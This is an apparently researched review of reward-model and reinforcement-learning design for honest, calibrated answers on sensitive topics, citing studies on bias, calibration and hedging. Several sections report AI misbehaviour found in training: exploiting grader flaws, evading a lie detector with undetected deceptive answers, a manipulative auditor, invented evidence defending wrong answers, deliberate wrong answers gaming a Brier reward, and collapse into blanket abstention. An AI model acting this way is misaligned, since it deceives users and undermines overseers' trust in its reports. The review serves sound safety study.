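A reward model can learn a political lean from data that seem unrelated to politics. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained reward models to score true statements above false ones. They used four datasets, which covered encyclopaedia facts, school science, questions that invite false answers, and simple true and false statements written by language models. They removed the few items with political content and trained models of three sizes on each dataset.

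They then scored 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements, matched by topic. The left-leaning statements got the higher average reward in 11 of the 12 combinations, and the gap was usually wider for larger models. The reward models favoured left-leaning statements on climate, energy and labour unions but right-leaning ones on taxes, so an average across topics could hide opposite biases.

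Fulay and colleagues tested whether style was responsible by training a much simpler model that uses only short sequences of words. Such a model has almost no way to learn what is true, so if it leaned the same way, the wording of the examples would be the likely cause. It leaned that way only for the machine-written facts. Style is therefore the best explanation for that dataset, which most resembles a stance classifier's training data, but the cause for the other three is still unclear. One side's statements may also fit the evidence better on a subject like climate change, or the lean may come from the pretrained model underneath, which is the source *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) names in its title.

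No one seems to have published a repeat of the experiment on newer models. A developer can run a version of it with little effort by writing equally accurate, equally direct answers that would please different sides, and checking whether the classifier gives them similar scores.

### How quickly a policy finds a shortcut

A flaw in a grader does no harm in training until the policy produces outputs that exploit it. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted flaws in a large judge to see when this happens. The reward was an ordinary judge's score plus a bonus whenever a second judge detected a chosen feature: specific words, a particular format, phrases of blessing, or praise for the answer itself. They trained a four-billion-parameter model on two datasets, with one bonus per run.

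In six of the eight runs, the model learned to earn the bonus while its ordinary score levelled off or fell. Self-praise was the most harmful on a medical benchmark, where the model's score fell from 42.8 before training to 36.1. Training without a bonus raised it to 47.4.

The shortcuts emerged anywhere from step 68 to step 478. They emerged early when the feature was about as common in successful answers as in unsuccessful ones during the first 60 steps, and late when it was much rarer in successful answers. This pattern comes from only six runs, but it makes sense because training reinforces whatever the high-scoring answers have in common. On sensitive topics, the starting model's informative answers are probably also its more direct ones, so a policy might learn to sound direct quite early.

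### Training with a lie detector

Stance graders use only the text of an answer, and a detector with access to the model's internal activity might do better. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested such a detector in a deliberately difficult setting. The detector helped to label the training data, and the simulated labellers preferred a deceptive answer to a truthful one unless the detector flagged the deception. Training therefore rewarded the policy for deceptive answers that the detector missed.

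Some policies became mostly honest, while others gave deceptive answers more than 85% of the time. Honesty was more likely when the detector caught over 90% of deceptive answers, when the policy learned from a fixed set of answers instead of generating its own, and when a strong KL penalty kept it close to an honest starting model. Cundy and Gleave recommend using a separate monitor that is kept out of training to check whether the policy has adapted to the detector.

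Some of these conditions would be hard to meet with a stance classifier. The best system that Tran Tan and Dinh Thien tried on politicians' answers detected only 19% of the evasions. And if the starting model refuses to discuss Tiananmen, a KL penalty keeps the policy close to the behaviour the developer wants to remove. But a stance reward needn't give undetected evasions a higher score than honest answers, whereas Cundy and Gleave's labellers valued undetected lies above honest answers, so the pressure towards dishonesty should be weaker.

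### Counterexamples with matched styles

In the toy example, the obvious remedy is to add the two middle rows to the training data. The developer would have the generator write direct answers that contain no information, labelled evasive, and roundabout answers that contain all the information, labelled balanced.

The developer needs to add both direct but empty answers and informative but roundabout ones. With only the direct but empty answers added, a classifier can fit the data by requiring both information and directness, for example with sigmoid(2c + 2s − 3), where c stands for information and s for directness. It would then score an informative but roundabout answer at 0.27 and count it as evasive.

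Bharadwaj and colleagues tested one-sided counterexamples on reward models. They took pairs of answers in which neither had a given feature, had GPT-4o add the feature to the rejected answer, and trained on the new pairs. The reward models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for list formatting and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery, because the reward models had not been favouring those features too much before the training. Developers should therefore measure a bias before trying to correct it.

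Varying the style of all the examples also helps. When Abbasiantaeb and colleagues told the generator to write as different kinds of user (formal, terse, slangy, aggressive), the accuracy of a small encoder on one company's data rose from 63.4% to 66.2%. Varying only the topic lowered it to 59.5%. Rewriting the examples after they were generated was usually less effective, and one of the rewriting models changed what the user was asking for in about 7% of cases. For a stance classifier, the developer would need to choose each example's style at random, independently of its label. Covering hundreds of sensitive topics in a single tone might achieve little.

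Fein and colleagues corrected finished reward models without retraining them. They averaged a model's internal representations of hedged answers, subtracted the average for the same answers without hedges, and scaled the result to length one. This gives a direction p that stands for hedging. They then removed that direction from the representation h of every new answer:

h − (p · h)p

The correction reduced biases about length, hedging and the order of options, and correcting all three at once lowered average accuracy on a general benchmark only from 70.1% to 69.3%. It worked poorly for agreement with the user, because it reduced the reward models' agreement with users who were right as well as with users who were wrong. A stance classifier could have the same difficulty with directness, because real answers to sensitive questions are often more direct than evasive ones.

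Removing a reward model's stylistic biases can make the models trained with it more truthful. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) describes a correction for biases such as a preference for lists and bold text. Models trained on preferences from the corrected reward models were more truthful in three of four settings.

### Comparing answers in pairs

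The best evidence for pairwise comparison comes from the auditor that Rosu and Wang trained, but it is only an analogy. When its outputs were scored separately, the auditor learned to announce conclusions it had not established, which resembles giving a direct but empty answer. Its methods also suffered. It ended up pressing models for confessions when it was rewarded for findings that seemed concerning, and it became aggressive and manipulative when it was given a yes-or-no reward on models with a planted behaviour.

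Comparing investigations in pairs led to better methods. The auditor, based on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, learned to run controlled experiments, varying the framing and comparing the responses. It scored 72.7 on audit quality, while the larger Claude Opus 4.6 scored 68.0. Pairwise comparison doesn't explain all of this, since half of that version's training focused on avoiding false alarms.

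The toy classifier suggests that comparing answers might help, because the style scores of two equally direct answers cancel, leaving only the difference in content. But GRPO already compares each answer's score with the group average, so subtracting one separate score from another would add nothing. The classifier would have to take both answers as input and learn to detect that one gives the death toll and the other doesn't. With eight answers per question, comparing every pair takes 28 judgements, while scoring each answer separately or comparing it with a single reference answer takes eight.

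Pairwise judges can still reward style. Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested three large models that compared answers side by side. The models chose the flattering version about 75 to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time, and they favoured vague answers more than people did.

### Scoring separate criteria

A rubric replaces the single label "balanced" with a list of criteria, each with its own score and weight. *From Constitutions to Control* converts Anthropic's published constitution for Claude into 329 criteria and uses 89 of them in its experiments. A large model scores each criterion, and the reward is the weighted sum of the scores. The initial weights come from fitting the scores to a model's own rankings of answers.

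Because the weights are visible, a developer can find faults that would stay hidden in an ordinary reward model. The weights fitted to Gemma's rankings rewarded sycophancy, even though the constitution guiding those rankings discourages it. When the researchers changed the sycophancy weight to a penalty, the trained models' ratings of a text depended much less on whether the user claimed to like it.

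The paper also tested whether a grader's bias passes to the policy. The researchers corrupted preference labels for job recommendations so that they increasingly favoured gender stereotypes. They fitted ordinary and rubric-based reward models to these labels, used each to select answers, and fine-tuned policies on the selected answers. As the labels became more biased, policies trained with ordinary reward models made more stereotyped recommendations, for films as well as jobs, while policies trained with the rubric changed little.

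The rubric gave this protection because it could record that an answer treated men and women differently, but not which of them the answer favoured. Political bias is harder to exclude this way because the rubric has separate items for liberal and conservative arguments, and biased labels could give one more weight than the other. When the researchers deliberately shifted those two weights, the trained models' political lean changed too, even on topics outside the training data. A developer could at least see such a shift in the weights and reverse it.

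Reinforcement learning puts more pressure on a grader than selecting answers for fine-tuning does. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* that rubrics don't remove the problem. They trained policies on medical and scientific questions with either a weak or a strong judge scoring the criteria. At regular checkpoints, they counted how many of the newly credited criteria a panel of three frontier models unanimously rejected.

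| Judge used in training | Rejected, medicine | Rejected, science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (GPT-4o-mini) | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong (GPT-OSS-120B) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The judges often gave credit for content that only resembled what the criterion required. In 21% of the cases where they gave credit by mistake, the answer was on the right topic but didn't make the specific claim. In 18%, the judge inferred a claim that the answer never stated. Both mistakes would be more likely with a criterion such as "explains what happened in Beijing" than with "states that troops fired on protesters."

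Even with the strong judge, models grading without the rubric rated the original policy's answers above the trained policy's. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Most of the rubric's criteria rewarded answers for including something, so adding material reliably raised the score.

Some newer methods try to make rubrics harder to exploit. One leaves out a random subset of the criteria at each training step, so that the rubric keeps changing during training. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs defects in the rubric before reinforcement learning begins. Either method could be combined with a stance classifier that scores answers on several narrow questions.

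### Fresh labels on the policy's own answers

Counterexamples and rubrics cover only the shortcuts that a developer has thought of. To catch others that the policy learns, the developer could also sample its answers during training, label them and retrain the classifier. In the toy example, 66% of the final answers are direct but empty, so a random sample of 200 would contain about 130 of them. At a minute each, one person could label the sample in under three and a half hours. Early in training, when the shortcut is still rare, a sample of the same size might contain too few examples to learn from, so the developer would have to repeat the process.

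There is little direct evidence on how well this works. Mahmoud and colleagues cite research suggesting that rubrics written before training can miss failures that emerge as the policy changes, and a classifier's examples probably have the same problem. The source of the labels also matters. *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk* (2025) tested small encoders on four benchmarks and concluded that labels from language models are not a safe substitute for human ones, even on tasks that look simple. If the model that wrote the original examples also labels the new ones, the labels may again reflect what that model treats as an honest tone rather than whether the answers are honest.

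Scores from a second judge can show when new labels are needed. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) regrades the policy's answers every 20 steps with a stronger judge from a different model family. If one judge consistently scores higher, the gap between their scores stays constant. If the gap keeps widening, the policy is probably learning to raise the training judge's score without improving its answers, and the answers on which the two judges disagree most should go to human labellers first.

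## When does penalising evasiveness produce overconfident answers?

Penalising evasiveness tends to produce overconfident answers when the model doesn't know the answer and the grader doesn't check whether claims are true. If the model knows the answer but has learned to withhold it, the same penalty can lead it to give that answer. A refusal may read the same in both cases, so a classifier that scores only the text can't distinguish the two.

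### Why a firm answer wins

Suppose a stance classifier scores a firm answer at 1 and a hedged one at 0.2, whether or not the claim is true. Let p be the model's belief, meaning the probability it assigns to the claim being right. On average the firm answer earns

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 1 = 1

and the hedged answer earns 0.2. The belief cancels out, so the firm answer wins by 0.8 whether the model is 99% sure or 1% sure. In the KL-penalised solution with β at 0.1, a gap of 0.8 multiplies the odds of the firm answer by e⁸, or about 3,000.

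Grading against an answer key can also reward guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) analyses tests that give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so it beats abstaining whenever p is above zero. The paper proves that abstaining is never the best response, whatever the test-taker believes. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it examines grade answers this way.

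"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer and stating the penalty in the question. A guess then earns more than zero on average only if p, the probability that it is correct, is above t. If t is 0.75, for example, a wrong answer loses 3 points. The table compares the average score for answering firmly with the score for hedging or abstaining.

| Belief | Stance reward (firm / hedged) | Accuracy (guess / abstain) | Mistakes cost 3 (guess / abstain) |
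|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 / 0.2 | 0.9 / 0 | 0.6 / 0 |
| 0.6 | 1 / 0.2 | 0.6 / 0 | −0.6 / 0 |
| 0.1 | 1 / 0.2 | 0.1 / 0 | −2.6 / 0 |

Accuracy grading favours the most probable guess. The stance reward scores a fabricated claim as highly as a well-supported one, so it doesn't encourage good guesses over bad ones.

### Models that know and models that don't

Some Chinese models sometimes deny an event and sometimes describe it correctly. Rewarding direct, informative answers can help such a model because it already produces the correct description some of the time. But the classifier must penalise firm denials as slanted, or the model will be rewarded for those too.

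If the model never learned the fact, the same reward reinforces whatever specific answer it produces. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Suppose a model refuses to answer 100 factual questions, although it knows the answers to 60. On the other 40, its guesses are right one time in ten. If training makes it answer everything firmly, it will get 64 right and 36 wrong. A model that knew only 20 of the answers would get 28 right and 72 wrong. The stance classifier would give both models the same score, because both answer every question firmly.

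A model may also be able to answer only part of a question accurately. It might correctly state that troops fired on protesters in Beijing but have no reliable information about how many of the injured a particular hospital treated. Penalising it for hedging about the number makes it more likely to invent one, and the accurate part of the answer may make the invented number more believable.

A grader can learn to treat justified and unjustified doubt differently, as kalomaze showed in an informal experiment described in *Reinforcement Learning for Knowledge Awareness*. When a user asked Qwen3-8B about a made-up researcher, it usually invented details. kalomaze built a grader by adding one trained layer, with about 16 million parameters, to a frozen copy of the same model. In the synthetic training examples about well-known people, the preferred answers were confident and the rejected ones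 falsely denied knowing the person. For made-up people, the preferred answers expressed doubt and the rejected ones invented facts. Because doubt was correct only for the made-up people, the grader couldn't succeed just by detecting a doubtful tone.

After about 300 steps of reinforcement learning, the policy had learned to question whether made-up people existed while still answering questions about real ones. In an earlier attempt, which used unequal numbers of real and made-up people and pushed the reward up without limit, the policy became more likely to deny knowing real people. kalomaze fixed this by balancing the questions and aiming for the range of scores that the preferred answers received, instead of the highest possible score.

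The grader was built much like a stance classifier, but it could draw on everything the eight-billion-parameter model had learned about the people. A small encoder that has learned little about them would have trouble making the same distinction.

### What reinforcement learning does to stated confidence

To measure calibration, researchers prompt a model to give a confidence level with each answer. They group the answers by stated confidence and compare each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that are correct. The average gap, weighted by group size, is the expected calibration error. A model whose stated confidence is always 100% but whose answers are correct 63% of the time has an error of 0.37.

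Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested whether learned reward models favour confident answers. They attached a high confidence score (7 to 10 out of 10) to one copy of an answer and a low one (0 to 3) to another. The reward models consistently preferred the copy with the high score, even for answers people had rejected as worse. On a test of common sense, models trained with such rewards also gave high confidence scores more often than before that training.

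The effect on calibration error was less consistent. Ordinary training with a learned reward model lowered Llama3-8B's error in nine of twelve comparisons (six datasets, each prompted in two ways). When Mistral-7B answered without written reasoning, the same training raised its error on five of the six datasets, mostly by small amounts.

A lower calibration error doesn't necessarily mean a model has become more cautious. When Llama wrote out its reasoning, its accuracy on school mathematics problems rose from 55% to 74% after training, and its calibration error fell from 0.44 to 0.26. If a model is overconfident at every level, its average stated confidence is its accuracy plus its calibration error, which gives about 99% before training and nearly 100% after it. The error fell because the model was right more often while still claiming to be almost certain.

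Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, found the same pattern with an answer key as the grader. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of the necessary paragraphs to create uncertainty. Rewarding only correct answers raised accuracy from 39.7% to 63.0% and lowered calibration error from 0.53 to 0.37. On six other datasets, accuracy barely changed and calibration error rose from 0.40 to 0.46. In both cases, the calibration error after training was about equal to the share of wrong answers, so the model was claiming near-certainty almost every time.

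Overconfidence also affected larger models. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, gave four leading models from late 2025 a set of 4,326 factual questions. When the instructions set the penalty for a mistake at the equivalent of 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering. The study doesn't show how much of this overconfidence came from reinforcement learning, and newer models may do better.

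The same study shows how choosing models by accuracy can preserve overconfidence. Each model answered every question twice and abstained if its answers disagreed. For GPT-5, this cut wrong answers from about 44% to 14% but also lowered accuracy from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the change.

### Does training make wrong answers more convincing?

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that training made models' mistakes harder for people to spot. A firm tone might do little harm if people could still spot them. The researchers trained one model to answer questions about long stories, using learned reward models to grade the answers, and another to write programs, using two simple tests to grade each program. People then had three minutes to judge each story answer or ten minutes to judge each program.

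Training increased the share of answers that people approved by 6 to 14 percentage points, but correctness barely improved. People also accepted more of the wrong answers. On the story questions, with a reward model trained for that task, the share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. For programs, it rose by 18.3 points. The trained story model defended its wrong answers with selective or invented evidence.

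In *Is the evidence in "Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" valid?* (2025), Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll reported serious faults in that paper's code. They posted the critique on the forum LessWrong on 1 December 2025, and a version appeared on ICLR Blogposts. The training code had cut the stories so short that 86 to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer the question, and the reward models never received the story. Because the policy usually couldn't find the right answer and the reward models couldn't recognise it, training could reward little besides persuasive writing.

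The critics then repeated the experiment with the general reward model, giving both it and the policy the full stories. They also used a newer model, Llama 3.1, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the stories short again and withheld them from the reward model, but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. Neither run reproduced the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy, so that pattern seems to depend on more than the shortened stories.

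Wen and colleagues responded in the LessWrong post that shortening long texts is common in reinforcement learning software, and that many companies can't afford to train on full-length texts. They had withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long source. They stood by the claim that the misleading behaviour was unintended, but accepted that people could disagree about what counts as unintended. The original paper didn't mention either limitation.

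The critique is convincing about ordinary training, where a developer would try to supply the information needed to answer. But the faulty set-up closely resembles a stance reward applied to a fact the model never learned, because in both cases the policy can't find the answer and the grader has no source to check it against. Wen and colleagues' result is therefore still a reason, though a weak one, to worry about stance rewards. The critics didn't repeat the tests with people or rerun the programming experiment, in which they had found less severe faults.

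### Rewarding "I don't know"

Rewarding a model for declining when it should is one way to counter the incentive to guess. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four models on mathematics with an answer key. Afterwards, no model refused more than 16% of the questions in any of three sets of unanswerable questions, and most models refused almost none. The researchers then used OpenAI's o3-mini to make some training problems unanswerable, for example by deleting a necessary number. They replaced 10% of the training problems with these and rewarded the model on them only for answering "I don't know".

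Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate rose from 2% to 90% on unanswerable mathematics problems written in the same way, and from 9% to 99% on unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located. Accuracy on five sets of answerable mathematics problems fell by up to 7 points. A smaller model with 1.5 billion parameters hardly improved on the unanswerable mathematics problems.

All the answerable test questions were in mathematics, so the results don't show whether the model also began to refuse factual questions it could answer. The model also earned no reward for admitting ignorance about an answerable problem. The reward taught it to recognise defective questions, which is different from recognising gaps in its own knowledge.

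A penalty for mistakes targets those gaps more directly. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. Answering has a higher expected reward than "I don't know" only if the model's confidence in its answer is above λ/(1 + λ), which is 50% when λ is 1 and 99% when λ is about 100. Kalai and colleagues proposed this rule for tests, and the paper uses it as a training reward.

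*TruthRL* (2025) explains why penalising wrong answers matters in GRPO. Suppose three of a group's four answers are wrong and the fourth is "I don't know". If all four score zero, the group provides no training signal. If the wrong answers score −1 instead, the mean is −0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The abstention gets an advantage of 1.73, and each wrong answer gets −0.58.

This signal can be too strong early in training. A model that is right 30% of the time earns 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average by answering, so it earns more by abstaining on every question. *KARL* (2026) found that fixed rewards of this kind could cause an early and irreversible collapse into abstention. Once every answer in a group is "I don't know", the scores are identical, so the model stops learning.

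Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, found a similar collapse in a maze game. The policy earned 1 for reaching the goal, nothing for failing and a smaller reward for retreating to a safe square. With a retreat reward of 0.1, it hardly ever retreated. At 0.3 and above, it soon stopped trying to reach the goal. Their alternative replaces the average reward with

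(1 − c) × log P(success) + c × log P(no error)

where c sets how cautious the policy should be. The logarithm of the success probability falls without limit as that probability approaches zero. The rarer success becomes, the harder training pushes to restore it.

On problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, the most cautious setting cut wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9%, while correct answers fell by only 3.1 points. The model must therefore have declined to answer at least 73% of the problems. That is much better than answering most of them wrongly, but the refusal rate might alarm a developer trying to reduce evasion.

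Evasiveness is a problem when a model withholds answers it knows. But a stance classifier that used CLARITY's labels, which group claims of ignorance with refusals, would also penalise the honest "I don't know" that these methods reward. If the classifier accepted every "I don't know", a censored model could use the phrase to avoid discussing Tiananmen.

### Scoring stated confidence

A developer can avoid choosing between a firm answer and silence by having the model state its confidence and then checking the answer. Let q be the stated confidence, and let y be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The Brier reward is

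1 − (q − y)²

If the model's belief is p, the average reward is

1 − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = 1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)²

Only the last term depends on q. It is zero when q equals p and lowers the reward otherwise, so the model does best by stating its actual belief. If that belief is 0.6, stating 0.6 gives an average reward of 1 − 0.24 = 0.76, while stating 1 reduces the average by 0.16 to 0.60.

Used alone, the Brier reward gives the full 1 point to a model that deliberately answers wrongly and states zero confidence, because its confidence is perfectly accurate. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) showed in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* that models exploit this flaw. When they trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model using answer keys, its accuracy on easy mathematics problems was 95.4% with a reward for correctness alone and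 0.03% with the Brier reward alone. With some of the flawed rewards, the model learned to reply "Unknown" with zero confidence.

Damani and colleagues prevent this by adding a point for a correct answer. Their reward is y − (q − y)². When the stated confidence equals the belief, its average is

p − p(1 − p) = p²

This rises with p, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct and then stating its confidence honestly.

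| Belief in the answer given | Brier reward alone | Correctness plus Brier (y − (q − y)²) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.79 | 0.09 |
| 0.6 | 0.76 | 0.36 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.81 |

With this reward, Damani and colleagues' model reached a calibration error of 0.03 on the task it was trained for, compared with 0.37 for the model rewarded only for correctness. Accuracy was almost the same, at 62.1% against 63.0%. The better calibration carried over to the six other datasets, where the error was 0.21 instead of 0.46 and accuracy was slightly higher, though an error of 0.21 is still large.

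If a developer doubles the weight on the Brier term, the average reward for an honest answer becomes p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below 0.5. The model then gets a higher reward on hard questions by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. Tan and colleagues found this on questions with missing source paragraphs. On the hardest ones, accuracy was 9.6% with the doubled weight, 20.3% with the ordinary weight, and 21.0% for a model rewarded only for correctness.

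Tan and colleagues also compared eight reward schemes that don't encourage deliberate mistakes. Rewarding only correctness produced the most overconfidence, while combining correctness with a Brier score produced good calibration. A developer who would rather a model be too cautious than too sure can choose a scheme that penalises overconfidence more heavily.

### When there is no answer key

The Brier reward needs a value for y, and many sensitive questions don't have an agreed one. An answer key can give the date of the Beijing shooting but not an agreed death toll, and disputes about values have no correct answer to put in a key. A long answer may also mix true and false claims, so the developer would have to check and score each one separately.

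When the record is disputed, whoever compiles the answer key decides what the model learns to be confident about. If the key contained only the Chinese government's figures, a perfectly trained model would state those figures with full confidence. The derivation would still hold, but the model's stated confidence would match its chance of agreeing with the government rather than its chance of being right.

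A large model with access to documents could check claims instead, but its mistakes would also affect the confidence that the policy learns to state. Suppose the model accepts every true claim and 30% of false ones. If the policy thinks a claim is 50% likely to be true, it should expect the model to accept the claim with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 65%. The policy then maximises its expected reward by stating 65% confidence, so a lenient judge trains overconfidence even with a scoring rule designed to reward calibrated confidence.

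Instead of using answer keys, Leng and colleagues raised the reward for stated confidence when an answer scored above the recent average and lowered it when the answer scored below. This reduced Llama's calibration error from 0.26 to 0.15 on school mathematics with written reasoning. Their grader was a learned reward model, whose scores were probably somewhat correlated with correctness. If a stance classifier replaced it, the policy would learn to state high confidence whenever its answer sounded balanced.

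Agreement between repeated answers is another possible substitute. A model that invents a birthday tends to give a different date each time, and the two-answer check that Kalai and colleagues tested catches many such guesses. But a model trained on propaganda may repeat the same falsehood every time, so agreement isn't enough to show that an answer is true.

The most practical option is probably to train calibration on questions with reliable answers and hope that it carries over to questions without them. Damani and colleagues' results on new datasets make this hope reasonable, but those datasets covered subjects such as trivia, science and mathematics. Only tests on censored facts could show whether calibration carries over when a model has also learned to withhold information.

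A developer can reduce the harm by changing what the stance classifier penalises. If an informative answer gets the same score with or without a hedge, the reward no longer favours false certainty, but it can still penalise answers that contain no information. In the opening example, the score for an informative hedged answer would rise from 0.2 to 1. The reward would then depend on whether the classifier can recognise which hedged answers are informative.

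## Can a classifier tell a justified hedge from an evasive one?

A classifier can't tell a justified hedge from an evasive one using only the answer, because the same sentence can be an accurate report of uncertainty in response to one question and evasive in response to another. It also needs information about the evidence or the model's knowledge.

### Four reasons to hedge

A model has good reason to hedge when it is unsure of the answer, the evidence is disputed, the answer depends on values, or the question rests on a false premise. Each invented answer below is justified in one case and evasive in the other.

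| Reason | Answer | Justified hedge | Evasive answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model is unsure | "I'm not sure who held that post." | "Who headed Xinjiang's government during the 2009 riots?", put to a model that never learned the name | The same question, put to a model that gives the name correctly in other conversations |
| Evidence is in dispute | "Accounts differ, and no independent inquiry has settled the matter." | "How many people died in Beijing on the night of 3 June 1989?" | "Did soldiers kill anyone in Beijing on the night of 3 June 1989?" |
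| Question turns on values | "There are serious concerns on both sides, and people weigh them differently." | "Should childhood vaccination be compulsory?" | "Do childhood vaccines cause autism?" |
| Premise is false | "I can't explain why, because the evidence doesn't show that this happened." | "Why did officials rig the 2020 American presidential election?" | "Why did Chinese troops fire on protesters in 1989?" |

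A classifier that receives only the answer must give both cases in a row the same score. If it also receives the question, it can tell the cases apart in the last three rows, provided it has learned that vaccines don't cause autism and that the shooting took place. In the first row, both cases have the same question and answer, so no classifier that receives only the conversation can tell them apart.

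A justified hedge can still be part of a poor answer. "Accounts differ" is true of the Beijing death toll, but the answer should also include the range of estimates if the model can produce it accurately.

### Two hedging rates

A falling evasion score can hide the loss of justified hedges. To expose it, a developer can sort the test questions beforehand into those that call for a hedge and those that don't, and then compute two rates:

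justified hedging rate = hedged answers to questions that call for a hedge ÷ all answers to those questions

unjustified hedging rate = hedged answers to the other questions ÷ all answers to those other questions

Suppose a developer tests a model on 100 questions of each type, before and after training against a stance classifier.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justified hedging rate | 80% | 30% | −50 points |
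| Unjustified hedging rate | 50% | 5% | −45 points |
| Gap between the rates | 30 points | 25 points | −5 points |

A developer who tracked only evasiveness would report a 45-point improvement and miss that the model now answers 70 of the 100 open questions without a hedge, up from 20. Reading a sample of the remaining hedges wouldn't reveal the problem either, because 86% of them are justified (30 of 35), up from 62% before training (80 of 130).

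The gap is a useful warning sign, but it can't replace the two rates. A model that hedges on every open question and 75% of settled ones also has a 25-point gap, but has the opposite problem. Other summaries can even move in the other direction from the gap. The odds of hedging were four times as high on open questions as on settled ones before training, and about eight times as high afterwards.

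*Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that existing models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, but it does not include a training comparison. These rates give an AUC of only 0.56, where 0.5 is chance, so hedging is a weak indicator of which answers are wrong. Sorting hedges by whether the answer is correct also covers only the first reason to hedge, because a correct summary of a disputed question still needs its hedges.

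Detecting hedges is easier than judging whether they are justified, although simple methods make mistakes. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) includes an audit that counts hedging words in answers on contested topics and treats a model as overconfident if more than 33% of its answers have none. The model in the example would pass before training, at 20%, and fail afterwards, at 70%. But a single "perhaps" in a long answer is enough for the answer to count as hedged. *Jagged Judges* (2026) instead has a large model rate hedging from 1 to 5 and instructs it to count opposing arguments as hedging, so a thorough survey of the abortion debate would get a high score.

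Neither method tests whether a hedge is warranted, and *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) found that word counts couldn't show this. It searched models' defences of their reasoning for concessions such as "you're right", and 96.7% of the defences contained none. The two-rate measure avoids this problem because people judge the questions in advance, so the software only has to detect hedges in the answers.

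### Raters and reward models that dislike uncertainty

Graders trained on human preferences tend to give hedged replies lower scores. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, tested an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project on questions about capital cities, varying how the reply expressed confidence. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones such as "I'm 100% certain" scored 0.82, and hedged ones scored −1.86.

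Zhou and colleagues then examined the human ratings behind that reward model. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the texts that raters rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. The difference is small, and raters may have rejected some hedged texts for other reasons. The reward model's scores are clearer evidence, because that test varied little except the phrasing. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences* looked for the features that predict raters' choices in six widely used datasets, and also found that raters tended to disfavour uncertainty.

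Newer reward models have the same fault. Fein and colleagues found that adding a hedge to the correct answer lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6% when they had to choose between it and a wrong answer. After the researchers removed the direction representing hedging, the models scored plain answers higher on questions where they had ranked the answers correctly, and scored hedged answers higher on questions where they had ranked them wrongly. A general penalty on hedges had apparently been masking useful information about which answers were doubtful.

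Losing justified hedges matters because people treat a plain statement as a confident one. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people only the opening words of an answer. Participants chose to rely on the answer nearly 90% of the time when the opening was plain, about as often as when it was emphatic. When the opening was hedged, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time.

In a follow-up game, players who saw five confidently worded wrong answers among the first 20 made the right choice 86% of the time in later rounds, when the wording matched the answers' accuracy again. Players who instead saw five needlessly hedged correct answers made the right choice 98% of the time. With about 25 players in each version, this is modest evidence that false confidence harms users more in the long run than unnecessary caution.

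A stance classifier trained on synthetic examples may still learn raters' preferences indirectly, because the language model that writes the examples has usually had preference training. Its "evasive" answers may therefore contain many more hedges than its "balanced" ones. A developer can check for this by counting the hedges under each label before training the classifier.

### Hedging before and after training

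The studies that compare stages of training used preference data or automatic checks, not stance classifiers. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 35,000 questions that a model shouldn't answer definitively, including questions with unknown answers, false premises or answers that depend on personal views. It counts caveats and expressions of uncertainty as abstentions, so its measure is close to the justified hedging rate.

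In Tülu 3, a series of open models with a version released after each training stage, fine-tuning on example answers and then on preferences raised abstention on most types of question. Reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers then lowered it. The small language model used to judge abstention matched human labels 88% of the time.

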